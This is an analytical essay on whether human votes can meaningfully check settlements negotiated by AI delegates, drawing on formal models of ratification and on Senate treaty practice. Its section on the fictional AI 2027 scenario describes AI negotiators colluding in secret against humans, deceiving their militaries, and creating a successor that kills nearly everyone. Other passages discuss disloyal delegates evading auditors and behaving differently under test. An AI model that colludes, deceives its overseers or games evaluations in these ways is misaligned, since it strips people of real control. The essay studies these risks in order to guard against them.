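# Human ratification of AI-negotiated settlements and the comprehension gap

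## What it means to ratify a deal negotiated by AI

Ratification is the approval a group must give before a finished agreement binds it. The United States Senate votes on treaties, union members vote on contracts, and electorates have voted on peace accords. Now that AI systems can negotiate, a common proposal for keeping people in charge is to let the systems bargain but require a human vote before any agreement takes effect. How much that vote protects people depends on whether the voters can judge the work of a negotiator far more able than they are.

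Suppose two communities share a claim to a large, mostly empty territory. One wants no building in a river valley it holds sacred. The other wants room for as many households as possible and does not much mind where. Each community (the principal) appoints an AI system as its negotiator (the delegate). The delegates bargain for an afternoon and return with a nine-hundred-page settlement that permanently divides land, water and mineral rights and sets up an automated body to enforce the division. The settlement comes with a summary and a recommendation to approve it. In two weeks, each community votes yes or no, without amendments. If either votes no, the status quo continues, under which nobody may build anything.

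### Why such deals may come

The hope behind such a settlement is moral trade, in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a small example and a large one. In the small one, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering, so Bob starts to recycle, Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. In the large one, most people might want a fairly familiar kind of utopia, while a minority wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, each group gets something very close to the best future it can conceive of, even if one group is far smaller.

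Such trades are rare today partly because they are hard to find and enforce. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect both obstacles to shrink. Enormous numbers of superintelligent delegates could search at length for exchanges, using few resources relative to the gains, and AI could make contracts "iron-clad". They are less hopeful about some cases. Two groups that both value worship but disagree about the deity have little to offer each other, and less than either could offer an environmentalist. Threats are a worse problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can commit to mistreating them unless he hands over resources. Ratification is a weak defence against this, because Bob's community would compare the deal with what happens if it refuses, and Alice's threat has already made refusal worse.

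Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) outlines a negotiation between AI delegates. Each delegate reads background documents and questions its principal to build a model of what the principal wants. It then negotiates with the other side's delegate through a neutral mediator, a third system that receives private information from each party without passing it on and searches for terms that all of them will like. If something important comes up and the delegate is unsure of its principal's view, it asks. Finally, it returns with a proposal and a strategic analysis that explains the tradeoffs and why getting more would be difficult.

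Ratifiers would rely most on that last document, which is written by the negotiator whose work they are judging. They could not easily check it against the other side's real limits, because the mediator keeps those confidential by design. Forethought acknowledges that high-stakes uses need a kind of security that does not exist yet, and that nobody has solved how to make a system serve a principal's deeper interests instead of flattering the principal in the short term. It thinks current systems are good enough for low-stakes trials, such as negotiating the office thermostat. AI agents have already bargained for people in an experiment called Project Deal.

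### Why the vote may come early, and why it may be final

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a reason not to wait until people understand the stakes, which is that some gains exist only while the outcome is unknown. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.) A homeowner and an insurer can both profit from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but after the strike they have nothing left to trade.

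Forethought applies this to the United States and China just before very rapid AI progress. Suppose each controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can take almost everything. Each is equally likely to win, and the winner will end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Suppose too that each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the winner's outcome scores 4 and the loser's scores 0, so the gamble averages 2, the same score as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal to split the resources evenly would guarantee each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

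The case for an even split weakens as one side becomes more likely to win. If the stronger power has a 90 per cent chance of winning, its gamble scores 3.6, equivalent to about 4,000 units, so it still prefers the split. Above roughly 92 per cent, it prefers the gamble to an even split, though it would still accept some larger share. A side that is certain to win gains nothing from sharing, which is why Forethought describes such deals as ones to make early or never.

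A deal is hard for a ratifier to judge because its value depends on each side's odds of winning. An even split is an excellent bargain for both sides if the odds are 50 per cent, but a bad one for the stronger side if its odds are 95 per cent. The treaty's wording would be the same in both cases, so whoever estimates the odds has a large influence on the vote. In an automated negotiation, that would probably be the AI delegate.

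Forethought's main worry is that people will make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. It counts a decision as a mistake if the reasoning was faulty even given what people knew at the time, not merely because someone regrets losing a fair bet. Its historical example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Amid hyperinflation and with no experience of share markets, most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with the assets. As safeguards, Forethought suggests a demanding test of understanding before anyone may sign, ways to void deals that were plainly misjudged, and a cap on how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps 10 per cent. It concedes that none of these is foolproof, but tentatively favours allowing some early deals anyway.

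A reader who commented under Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the same paper, objected that stronger parties have often broken agreements once they could. Forethought itself is fairly unsure about enforcement between great powers, though more hopeful than not. MacAskill describes the strongest mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power that wants to fix a constitution in place could train an AI to understand it and aim to enforce it, then give that AI control over the police and military. The power could store copies of the AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions have not drifted. Two countries could do the same with a treaty, provided that each can verify that the other's military and police systems are loyal to it.

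A legislature that approves a bad treaty today can usually withdraw from it, renegotiate it or quietly stop complying. The kind of AI enforcement MacAskill describes does not exist, but if it did and worked as described, ratification could be the last point at which the principals have any say. Better enforcement would therefore make careless approval more harmful.

### A fictional treaty

The best-known picture of such a deal going wrong is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, with two alternative endings. It is meant as a best guess at one of many possible futures. In the "race" ending, by 2028 the leading American system, Agent-5, still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations". Agent-5 and China's system, which has somewhat different goals,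 secretly agree to support each other against the humans, and each persuades its own side's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons.

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China build up arms until 2029, when their governments agree to stop after much AI-assisted debate. The AIs propose the central term, that a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 will replace both of them and will want both nations, and everyone else, to flourish. America replaces its chips under international monitoring, China goes through a similar procedure, and people see the result as a diplomatic victory. But the compromise is actually between the two AIs. Consensus-1 inherits their goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

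The AI 2027 scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence about what AI systems will do, but it is useful because it shows specifically where the check fails. The monitors were there to confirm that the new system really replaced the old ones, and in the story it does. But the goals of Consensus-1 mattered more, and only the AI negotiators could have explained those. No senate or electorate votes in the story, though it is hard to see what a vote would have added. AI 2027 also says that a jointly built AI bound to a treaty would be a good idea if people knew how to align superintelligence, that is, how to make it reliably pursue the goals they give it. The pessimism of this ending is therefore about the AI negotiators, not the form of the deal.

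In the scenario, the delegates are disloyal and the humans cannot assess the settlements the delegates bring them. These problems can occur separately. Even if the delegates were perfectly loyal, much of the second problem would remain. In the territory case, the first community's delegate might sincerely believe that an upstream reservoir respects the valley, and the members might learn otherwise only when the water rose.

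### What ratification is, and what it is for

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives the standard account of ratification in international politics. It divides a negotiation into two levels. At Level I the negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and at Level II each side's constituents decide separately whether to accept it. Both sides must accept the identical text, so constituents can only accept or reject it, and any amendment reopens the talks. Putnam uses "ratification" broadly, for any process needed to endorse or carry out an agreement. In this sense, ratification fails if unions in a debtor country refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. For a vote on an AI-drafted settlement, the relevant sense is narrower: approval of a finished text before it binds.

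People can also control a negotiator in ways that are easy to confuse with ratification. They can give instructions beforehand, or vote to grant their leaders a mandate, but they then decide without the full text that ratifiers have. They can be consulted while the talks go on. Putnam observed that negotiators often try out possible agreements on their constituents, and the delegate in Forethought's sketch does something similar when it returns with questions. Consultation can change the terms, which an up-or-down vote cannot, although in the sketch the delegate decides which questions are important enough to ask. People can also review a deal afterwards. Courts release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, and the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years. Reviewers can see what the deal actually did, which ratifiers cannot, but by then it has been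 in force for some time.

A ratification vote has four functions, and it can perform some while failing at others. The most obvious is screening out bad deals. *When the People Have the Final Say* recounts how Colombian voters in 2016 rejected the government's peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas by less than one percentage point, and President Santos had to renegotiate parts of it. Screening can also work without a vote. Putnam's example is the arms-for-hostages deal, which the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted but which collapsed as soon as it became public.

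The second function is bargaining leverage, since a negotiator who must win a vote at home has a reason to refuse concessions. The third is legitimacy, because the vote gives members and outsiders grounds for treating the terms as the group's own choice. The fourth is the principals' commitment to the result. Putnam distinguished cheating from what he called involuntary defection, in which a party cannot deliver because its constituents refuse to go along. A yes vote reassures the other side about involuntary defection. *Shotgun Referendums*, an article on popular votes in peace settlements, suggests that a referendum's perceived legitimacy may also help prevent later breaches.

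Only screening clearly requires voters to understand the deal. They can provide leverage as long as they might say no, whatever their reasons, and commitment as long as they feel bound. Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy requires understanding. A vote could therefore look healthy by most measures, with high turnout, a clear result and general acceptance afterwards, yet fail to screen the deal at all. I expect strong AI enforcement would make this worse, because compliance would depend less on voters' sense of commitment, and legitimacy would be the main thing the vote still provided.

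### The comprehension gap

The comprehension gap is the distance between what ratifiers grasp of a deal and what they would need to grasp in order to judge it. It helps to break it into four questions:

1. Did the voters read the text? In the territory case that means about 64 pages a day for two weeks.
2. Did they understand the clauses? A member may read that the valley is protected "subject to schedule 14" and have no idea what schedule 14 allows.
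3. Did they foresee the effects? Every clause might be clear and the consequences still obscure, as with the reservoir upstream.
4. Did they know what else the delegate could have obtained? Perhaps the other community, which did not mind where it built, would have given up the whole watershed.

A good summary helps with the first two questions, if it is honest. The third requires prediction, which AI might also help with. Forethought has sketched "charter tech", tools that would read a proposed set of rules, forecast how people would behave under them and look for ways the rules could be abused. Voters would still need grounds for trusting such a tool, and those grounds would be rather poor if it came from the same developer as the delegate.

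The fourth question looks like the hardest, because the text doesn't reveal the other side's real limits and the other side has every reason to hide them. In Forethought's example with even odds, any share above 100 units out of 10,000 beats having no deal, so a delegate that secured 300 could truthfully tell its principal that the offer was worth three times as much as no deal. Voters who knew only that would approve it, without learning that an even split would have suited both powers.

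Many voters will skip all four questions and follow a cue, such as an endorsement from a party or a union leader they trust. This can work well, but it leaves the endorser to answer the questions, and when the negotiator is an AI, the endorser may be no better able to answer them than the voters.

Voters rubber-stamp a deal when they would have approved it whatever it contained. A large majority does not prove rubber-stamping, because a delegate that expects voters to reject bad deals will bring them only deals they should accept, and those will all pass. The better test is whether a worse deal would also have passed.

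The test for rubber-stamping is whether ratifiers would reject a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal. Whether they get a good share of the gains is a separate question. Suppose the ratifiers in the example of the two powers approve 5,000 units. If they would also have approved 300, they are not rubber-stamping, because 300 still beats the gamble. They are in the position Congresswoman Lynn Martin described when she voted for the 1986 tax reform despite her worries about it: "the choice is between this bill and the death of tax reform." If the ratifiers would also have approved 50 units, which is worse than the gamble, they are rubber-stamping.

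A real vote cannot settle this directly, since voters see only one text. An experimenter can get closer by giving different groups different versions and comparing approval rates. For the territory settlement, a second version could include a clause on page 600 that ends the valley's protection after forty years, and the experimenter would check whether the first community's yes vote falls.

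## What a yes-or-no vote can protect in theory

A community could read and understand all nine hundred pages of its settlement and still gain nothing from the vote, because a yes-or-no vote lets it choose only between accepting the text and refusing it. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of such votes for school boards, prosecutors, company managers and diplomats. None of the models includes an AI delegate, but most of the results still apply, because they depend on who writes the text and what each side knows, and it makes little difference whether the drafter is a person.

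### The drafter's advantage

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local votes on public spending, such as school budgets. An official makes one proposal, and residents either accept it or fall back on a spending level that the law sets in advance. Romer and Rosenthal call this official the agenda setter and assume that the setter wants the largest budget voters will pass. The setter may want this for sincere reasons, as in their typical case of a school superintendent who believes in the schools.

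Suppose outcomes lie on a scale from 0 to 10. The status quo is 1, the voter's ideal is 4, and the drafter's ideal is 10. If the voter judges every outcome by its distance from 4, then 7 is exactly as good as the status quo, and anything between them is better. The drafter therefore proposes 7, the voter accepts (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes), and the voter ends up exactly as well off as with no deal. If rival drafters could make offers, one could beat 7 with 6, another could beat 6 with 5, and so on until somebody offered 4. With a single text on the ballot, the voter has no way to hold out for 4.

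The highest proposal that passes is twice the voter's ideal amount, minus the status quo amount, so the drafter gains as the status quo gets worse for the voter. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, and if it is bad enough they will approve a sum that every one of them thinks is too large. Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to Oregon, where school districts could levy a base amount tied to their 1916 spending without asking voters. Districts with a low base had to ask voters for more each year, and a rejection would leave the schools with almost no money. Romer and Rosenthal expected these districts to end up spending more, but had not yet tested this.

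They also concluded that a large majority of voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without their approval, because when every dollar needs a vote, refusal means no schools. For the same reason, they warned that "zero-base" rules, under which programmes lapse unless legislators renew them, could strengthen the agencies that legislators hoped to discipline. An AI-drafted settlement that expires after thirty years unless voters renew it would raise the same problem, because if expiry meant chaos, whoever drafted the renewal could ask for a great deal.

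All this assumes that voters know exactly what they are voting on. If they instead read every proposal as 2 points lower than it is, a proposal of 9 looks like 7 and passes. Yet it is 5 points from the voter's ideal, and rejecting it would have left the voter only 3 points away.

| Outcome if voters refuse | Highest proposal that passes if voters read it correctly | Highest proposal that passes if voters read it as 2 points lower |
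|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |

In every row of the last column, the voter is 2 points worse off than with no deal. The vote keeps the drafter from going past the point where the deal looks no better to the voter than refusal. If the voter misreads the deal, that point shifts by the size of the error.

A drafter can get a similar result while describing the deal accurately if voters are wrong about what happens when they refuse. Voters who believe refusal means 0 when it means 1 will accept 8. Romer and Rosenthal could ignore this possibility because the law fixed the fallback and the setter could not change it. In Forethought's example of the two great powers, no law fixes the fallback, and voters would probably have only the delegate's estimate of it. If voters are wrong about both the deal and the fallback, they will accept 10.

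Errors in the other direction can help voters. Voters who read every proposal as 2 points higher than it is will reject 7, which looks to them like 9, so the drafter has to come down to 5, only 1 point from their ideal. Voters who overestimate by 3 get their ideal, 4. Overestimating stops helping at 6 points, when no proposal the drafter would make looks acceptable. It helps only if the drafter knows how much voters overestimate and adjusts the proposal before the vote. Otherwise, voters turn down deals that would have suited them.

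Having several drafters compete is an obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. Romer and Rosenthal show that with more than one voter, open competition can leave every text losing to some other text, whereas a single drafter always produces a decision. In a settlement between two communities, a rival draft would also have to satisfy the other side. Their follow-up, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), considers uncertain turnout and how a setter might exploit a series of votes. A drafter who can return with a new text after a defeat risks little by making a high demand first.

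### When the drafter also writes the briefing

Voters who distrust an adviser and reason perfectly about the adviser's motives can still approve many bad deals. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants justice. In ratification, the adviser corresponds to the prosecutor and the voters to the judge.

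In a hypothetical example, 30 of every 100 deals that delegates bring home are good for the voters and 70 are bad. The voters cannot tell which is which, and they approve a deal only if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being good. Without advice they would reject every deal, since each has only a 30 per cent chance. With honest advice they would pass the 30 good deals. An adviser who wants as many approvals as possible does best by following a fixed rule of recommending every good deal and 3 in 7 of the bad ones, which makes 60 recommendations. The voters know the rule and work out that half the recommended deals are good, so they approve all 60, including 30 bad ones.

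This advice does not make the voters right more often. They would have been right 70 times in 100 by rejecting everything, and with the adviser they are still right 70 times, rightly approving 30 settlements and rightly rejecting 40.

The adviser also recommends rejection 40 times in 100, and each of those recommendations is right. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them, which makes him more believable to the rest. So a delegate that sometimes advises against its own draft has not shown that its other recommendations are sound.

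The example makes a strong assumption, that the adviser commits to a rule in advance and reports its result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that some real cases come close, such as prosecutors who must by law disclose evidence, or drug trials that researchers must register before they start. They also prove that an adviser who cannot commit in this way can never do better against rational listeners, so 60 is a ceiling when voters are rational. If voters naively believe that the adviser recommends only good deals, the adviser can get all 100 approved, including the 70 bad ones.

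An AI delegate might fit the assumption better than most human advisers do, because testers could run it through thousands of invented negotiations and measure how often it recommends a bad deal. But the testers would have to be able to recognise a bad deal themselves, and the delegate would have to behave the same way in tests as in real negotiations.

Voters who insist on better odds let fewer bad deals through. If they approve only when a deal is at least 75 per cent likely to be good, the adviser can get at most 10 bad deals approved by mixing them in with the 30 good ones. A permanent settlement may well deserve this standard, since the loss from a bad one could be much larger than the gain from a good one.

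Hiring an independent auditor is another possible fix, but a mediocre auditor may not help if the adviser knows the auditor's success rate. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little extra information would help a judge who is exactly undecided, but the adviser can adapt. Suppose an auditor catches half of all bad deals and never flags a good one. If the adviser keeps to the old rule, the auditor catches 15 of the 30 bad deals and 15 get through. An adviser who knows about the auditor will recommend 60 bad deals instead of 30, so 30 still get through and voters again approve 60 deals, half of them bad. The adviser runs out of bad deals to add only if the auditor catches more than 4 in 7. An auditor who catches 80 per cent would let 14 through. A mediocre auditor might still help if the adviser didn't expect the audit.

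### The right to decide and the power to decide

The voters in these examples weigh the information they have, but real voters also choose how much to find out. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board that they seldom control, and the board may in turn approve whatever the executives bring it.

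In one model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike, and for each party at least one is bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each can work to find out what the projects are worth, and more work means a better chance of success. The agent then recommends a project. If the principal has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts the agent's recommendation, because their interests overlap enough that it is usually worth something to her, while a project chosen at random might be a disaster. In that case she still has the right to say no, but the agent is making the decision.

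How closely the voter examines a proposal depends on what she expects to gain. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her, the agent's favourite is worth 60 to her on average, and the agent always knows which is which. Finding out for herself gains her 40. If the agent's interests are closer to hers, so that its favourite is worth 90 to her, finding out gains her only 10. If investigating takes effort equivalent to a loss of 20, she will investigate only in the first case. In general, the gain from being informed is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value of her favourite project, α is the share of that value she gets from the agent's favourite, and e is the agent's chance of being informed. She therefore has less reason to check the agent's work when the agent is more likely to be informed or its interests are closer to hers.

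A highly capable AI delegate would strengthen this effect, because the deals it wrote would also be harder to check. Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal knows how closely the agent's interests match her own, but ratifiers of an AI-drafted settlement would have to guess. If they overestimate the match, they will check too little, and they may not discover the mistake from the deals themselves.

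In their account, an overloaded principal endorses many decisions she would otherwise have changed, and urgency has the same effect. Members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished thesis before getting involved usually have to accept it. The community with two weeks to study its settlement is in much the same position.

Leaving the agent alone has an advantage in this model, because a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him works less hard to find good projects. This may not apply to an AI delegate, which need not care about perks or a career.

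A principal who cannot investigate a proposal can still use her veto to demand proof. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify at no cost, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. If one project would leave the principal worse off than doing nothing, and the agent can supply hard information, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that its proposal is not the harmful one. The community in the territory case could announce beforehand that it will reject any text without a verifiable guarantee that no household gets less water than it has today. That would screen out one kind of loss, but the voters would still not know whether the delegate could have won them more.

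### The vote as a bargaining chip

Ratification can protect people against the other side as well as against their own delegate. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that a negotiator's power "often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". Putnam applied this idea to win-sets, the deals that each side's ratifiers would approve over the status quo, and argued that a small win-set can be a bargaining advantage.

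Suppose two communities are dividing 100 units of water. Voters in the valley community will approve any deal that gives them at least 30, and their neighbours will approve any deal that gives them at least 40, so the valley can get anything from 30 to 60. Now suppose the valley requires a two-thirds majority, and the members whose votes it needs want at least 50. The range shrinks to between 50 and 60, and every remaining deal is good for the valley. But if the valley requires unanimity and one member insists on 65, no deal is possible. Putnam illustrates the same point with a diagram. Shrinking a side's win-set, the range of deals its voters would ratify, improves its terms until the two sides' win-sets no longer overlap. American negotiators used a strict ratification requirement this way in the Panama Canal talks, when they warned that the treaty would need the votes of 67 senators.

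The leverage disappears if the other side knows that the voters will approve anything. If the valley community would accept zero units, its neighbours' delegate has no reason to offer much more. Voters' trust in their own delegate can also weaken the delegate's position. Putnam repeats a remark by members of the United Auto Workers who neither understood nor agreed with their leader Walter Reuther's profit-sharing plan: "if the Red Head wants it, I will go along." Such loyalty makes a deal easier to ratify, which makes it easier for the other side to push the negotiator for concessions.

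Misunderstanding lowers the floor in the same way. If a summary makes 20 units look like 30, the valley community's voters will approve 20, and a delegate on the other side who can predict this will offer 20. Putnam found that negotiators are often badly misinformed about politics on the opposing side, which leaves room for bluffing. AI delegates that could forecast a vote accurately would remove much of that room. The comprehension gap would then lead to a worse offer for the community before anyone voted, even if its own delegate was loyal.

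In later models, ratifiers who prefer every possible deal to the status quo cannot credibly threaten to reject one, so the requirement to win their vote changes nothing. Large gains from trade, which are the reason for wanting AI-negotiated settlements, could produce this situation. Humphreys argues in *Strategic Ratification* that the result depends on assuming that ratifiers treat each offer as the last. In Humphreys's model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and if the other negotiator or the ratifier rejects one, the talks continue and everyone loses time. A ratifier who would accept anything in a single vote can now refuse a poor offer and wait for a better one. The ratification requirement then consistently helps negotiators, except in extreme cases where they are very impatient and the benefits are hard to divide.

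Under these rules voters could keep their leverage even when every deal beats no deal. But they would have to judge whether a better offer was likely to follow, which is harder than judging whether the current one beats the status quo. They would also need time to wait for that offer, and the deals that Forethought describes as ones to make "early or never" might not leave much.

Most tests of Schelling's idea come from the European Union. Slapin (2011), in *Veto Power*, split the negotiation of the EU's Treaty of Amsterdam into many decisions and compared each government's preferences with the result. Small states sceptical of integration got their way most often, and Slapin found "some support" for the idea that governments under tight constraints at home bargained from a stronger position. Slapin's earlier article on the same treaty was firmer, finding that size brought no extra bargaining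 strength, while ratification constraints "seem to confer power". Hug and Koenig (2002) also found that these constraints help explain the final text. Meunier, who studied trade talks between the EU and the United States, credits the EU's frequent successes to the institutional arrangements that bind its negotiators.

This evidence is moderate. The Amsterdam findings come from one treaty among fifteen states, and sceptical governments would have done well anyway, because a treaty that needs unanimity favours whoever wants the least change. Domestic constraints seem to matter much less in the EU's ordinary law-making.

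Slapin adds that a veto gives a state power only if the others cannot credibly threaten to go ahead without it. If they can, the state may have to accept terms it dislikes to avoid being excluded. This matters for any settlement with many parties. A small community that refuses to ratify a settlement with a hundred others might find that they sign it anyway and divide what is left.

### Whether more voters help

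An electorate can judge a deal more reliably than a single ratifier because it has more people. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Take 1,001 voters who each have a 51 per cent chance of judging a deal correctly. On average about 510 will be right, roughly ten more than a majority needs, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time. With 10,001 voters, it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

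The same arithmetic works against voters who are slightly worse than chance. If each is right 49 per cent of the time, the majority of 1,001 voters is right only 26 per cent of the time, and the majority of 10,001 only about 2 per cent.

The benefit of adding voters depends on their errors being independent. If all 1,001 voters follow one briefing that is right 51 per cent of the time, so is the majority, and adding a million more voters changes nothing. A briefing that only influences voters does nearly as much damage. Suppose it is sound 60 per cent of the time, when each voter is 70 per cent likely to judge correctly, and misleading the other 40 per cent, when each voter is only 22.5 per cent likely to do so. Each voter is still right 51 per cent of the time on average. But the majority is almost always right when the briefing is sound and almost always wrong when it misleads, so it is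 right about 60 per cent of the time, however many more people vote.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also point out that advising many listeners publicly is essentially the same problem as advising one, because the listeners all come to hold the same belief. A million rational voters who hear only the delegate's recommendation would approve the same 30 bad deals that one voter would. Voters could each consult their own AI assistant, but many of the assistants' mistakes will coincide if they run on the same few models.

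Voters in a large group also have less reason to study the deal. In the group of 1,001, one person's vote decides the result about 2 per cent of the time, so two weeks of careful reading will usually not affect the outcome. Aghion and Tirole describe the same effect in companies, where each owner has less reason to intervene when several owners share the gains.

### Deals that never reach a vote

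Negotiators think about the vote while they bargain, and avoid deals they expect voters to reject. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions. Putnam observes in a footnote that negotiators who knew both win-sets with certainty would never bring home an agreement that voters would reject. Defeats happen because negotiators misjudge their voters. According to Hug and Koenig, governments in the Amsterdam talks dropped about half of the issues in an ambitious draft to reach a consensus. Ratification results do not show these omissions.

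A long run of approvals is therefore as hard to interpret as a single large majority. It proves neither that voters study the texts nor that they would approve whatever they were given. Rejections would also become rarer as delegates got better at predicting votes, so very capable delegates should win approval easily whether or not voters review the texts carefully.

Delegates anticipate what voters will notice. In the example where voters misread proposals by 2 points, a drafter who knows about the error will hold back a proposal of 9.5 and send 9. The voters have influenced the text, but they still end up worse off than if they had refused.

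Putnam writes that negotiators trying to get a deal ratified value a concession by how many votes it adds, so a small one to wavering voters can be worth more than a large one to people who would have voted yes anyway. Because each negotiator also needs the other side to ratify the deal, he says the two are often "in collusion" to sell it on both sides. Two AI delegates instructed to reach a ratifiable agreement would have the same incentive. They could place the benefits where undecided voters would see them, and put the burdens in schedules that few people read or on members certain to vote no.

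### When checking is easier than finding

Voters can check some features of a settlement without being able to write one, just as a sudoku that takes half an hour to solve can be checked in a minute. For example, a voter or a simple program can check whether the water shares add up to no more than the river carries, and whether every household keeps at least what it has now. Neither check requires knowing how the delegate arrived at the terms.

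Loopholes are different because they are much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Once a member finds the exception in schedule 14 that allows building in the valley, she can show it to everyone in five minutes. Showing that no such exception exists means examining how all the clauses interact. If each of the nine hundred pages held a single clause, there would be 404,550 pairs of clauses, and checking one pair a minute around the clock would take 281 days. The community's chance of catching a loophole therefore depends less on how diligent the average voter is than on whether a few people have the skill and a strong motive to look for one, and enough time to tell the others.

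Forecasts are harder to check. Judging whether an upstream reservoir will leave the valley dry in forty years takes about as much knowledge of rivers as making the prediction did. It is harder still to check whether the delegate could have obtained more, since a full answer would require negotiating again. One partial test is to produce a better text that the other side is willing to sign, which would disprove the claim that nothing better was available. But the other side usually has no reason to cooperate.

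Voters could also apply a rough standard of fairness. Putnam notes that an obvious solution such as a 50–50 split can be easier to win support for at home. In Forethought's example of the two powers, voters who insisted on a roughly equal split would have rejected a share of 300 units out of 10,000 without knowing anything about the other side's limits. The standard is less reliable when a settlement divides different kinds of goods. An equal division of land may hide a very unequal division of water, and a delegate who knows that voters like equal shares can choose which goods to divide equally.

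The delegate also affects how easy a settlement is to check, because it decides how long the text is and what evidence comes with it. Putnam cites an observation by Gilbert Winham, a scholar of trade negotiations, that complexity can strengthen a negotiator against the organisation he represents. Voters could use the vote to control the form of the text by announcing in advance that they will reject any settlement whose central promises they cannot verify, whatever the summary says. The delegate might then have to give up some good terms that are hard to explain.

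### Knowledge the delegate did not use

A loyal delegate that knows everything its voters know, including what they care about, would already have turned down any deal they would be right to reject. A yes vote then changes nothing and a no vote is probably a mistake, although the threat of a no may have won better terms from the other side. The vote helps as a check on the delegate only if voters know something that the delegate ignored or never learned. For example, members may care about a valley in ways that no questionnaire brought out, or they may have evidence that the delegate misdescribed an earlier deal.

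If the delegate is loyal, the members should tell it such things before the talks, while the terms can still change, which leaves them little to add at the ballot. A disloyal delegate can plan around whatever they tell it, as the adviser planned around the auditor, so they would do better to keep back some of their knowledge and their ways of checking. But they have to choose before they know which kind of delegate they have, and if they could tell, they would hardly need the vote for protection.

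## How legislatures and electorates have approved treaties

The United States Senate has voted on treaties since 1789. It has professional staff and a committee that can call witnesses, and it can deliberate for years and attach conditions to its approval. Voters in the territory case would have none of these advantages. If such resources can substitute for each member's own understanding of a text, the Senate's record is the most likely place to see it.

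### From signature to ratification

The framers of the Constitution seem to have wanted senators involved before a treaty was finished. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), governments in the 1780s generally felt obliged to ratify whatever their envoys signed, provided the envoys had followed their instructions. A legislature that wanted influence therefore had to shape the instructions, which looked practical for a Senate of 26 members who expected few treaties. In August 1789 President Washington came to the Senate chamber for advice and consent on a pending treaty, and *Treaties*, a short history on the Senate's website, describes his frustration when the senators sent it to a committee. Within several years presidents were submitting finished treaties instead. The duty to ratify lapsed, because a Senate that could not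 refuse a finished treaty would have had no role in making it.

Today the president chooses and instructs the negotiators and decides whether to sign the treaty. Signing ends the negotiation. The president then sends the treaty to the Senate, sometimes after a long delay, but occasionally never does. An accompanying letter from the Secretary of State usually describes and analyzes the treaty in detail, so the department that negotiated the treaty also writes the senators' first guide to it.

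The treaty goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, which usually takes it up within a year or two, holds a hearing and writes a report. The committee can recommend approval or rejection, send the treaty on without a recommendation, or do nothing. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, but the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty stays before the committee until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to send it back.

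On the floor, senators may amend the treaty itself, but they usually skip that stage and turn to the resolution of ratification, the document by which the Senate gives its consent. They can attach several kinds of conditions to the resolution.

| Condition | What it does | Must the other party agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes the text of the treaty | Yes |
| Reservation | Changes American obligations, not necessarily the text | Yes |
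| Understanding | Clarifies a provision without altering it | No |
| Declaration | States the Senate's opinion on issues the treaty raises | No |
| Proviso | Deals with American law or procedure | No |

If a Senate condition alters an international obligation, the president is expected to send it to the other side, whatever the Senate called it. The Senate can attach conditions by a simple majority, but approving the treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present. The president, not the Senate, then ratifies the treaty by signing an instrument of ratification, and may decline to do so if the Senate's conditions are unacceptable. A treaty between two countries usually takes effect when they exchange these instruments.

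The Senate's vote differs most clearly from the up-or-down votes in the formal models because senators can attach conditions. In 1978, Senator Dennis DeConcini won a condition to one of the Panama Canal treaties that would let American troops reopen the canal if it closed. Panama nearly rejected the treaty over the condition, and Senate leaders added a statement disclaiming any right to interfere in Panama's internal affairs.

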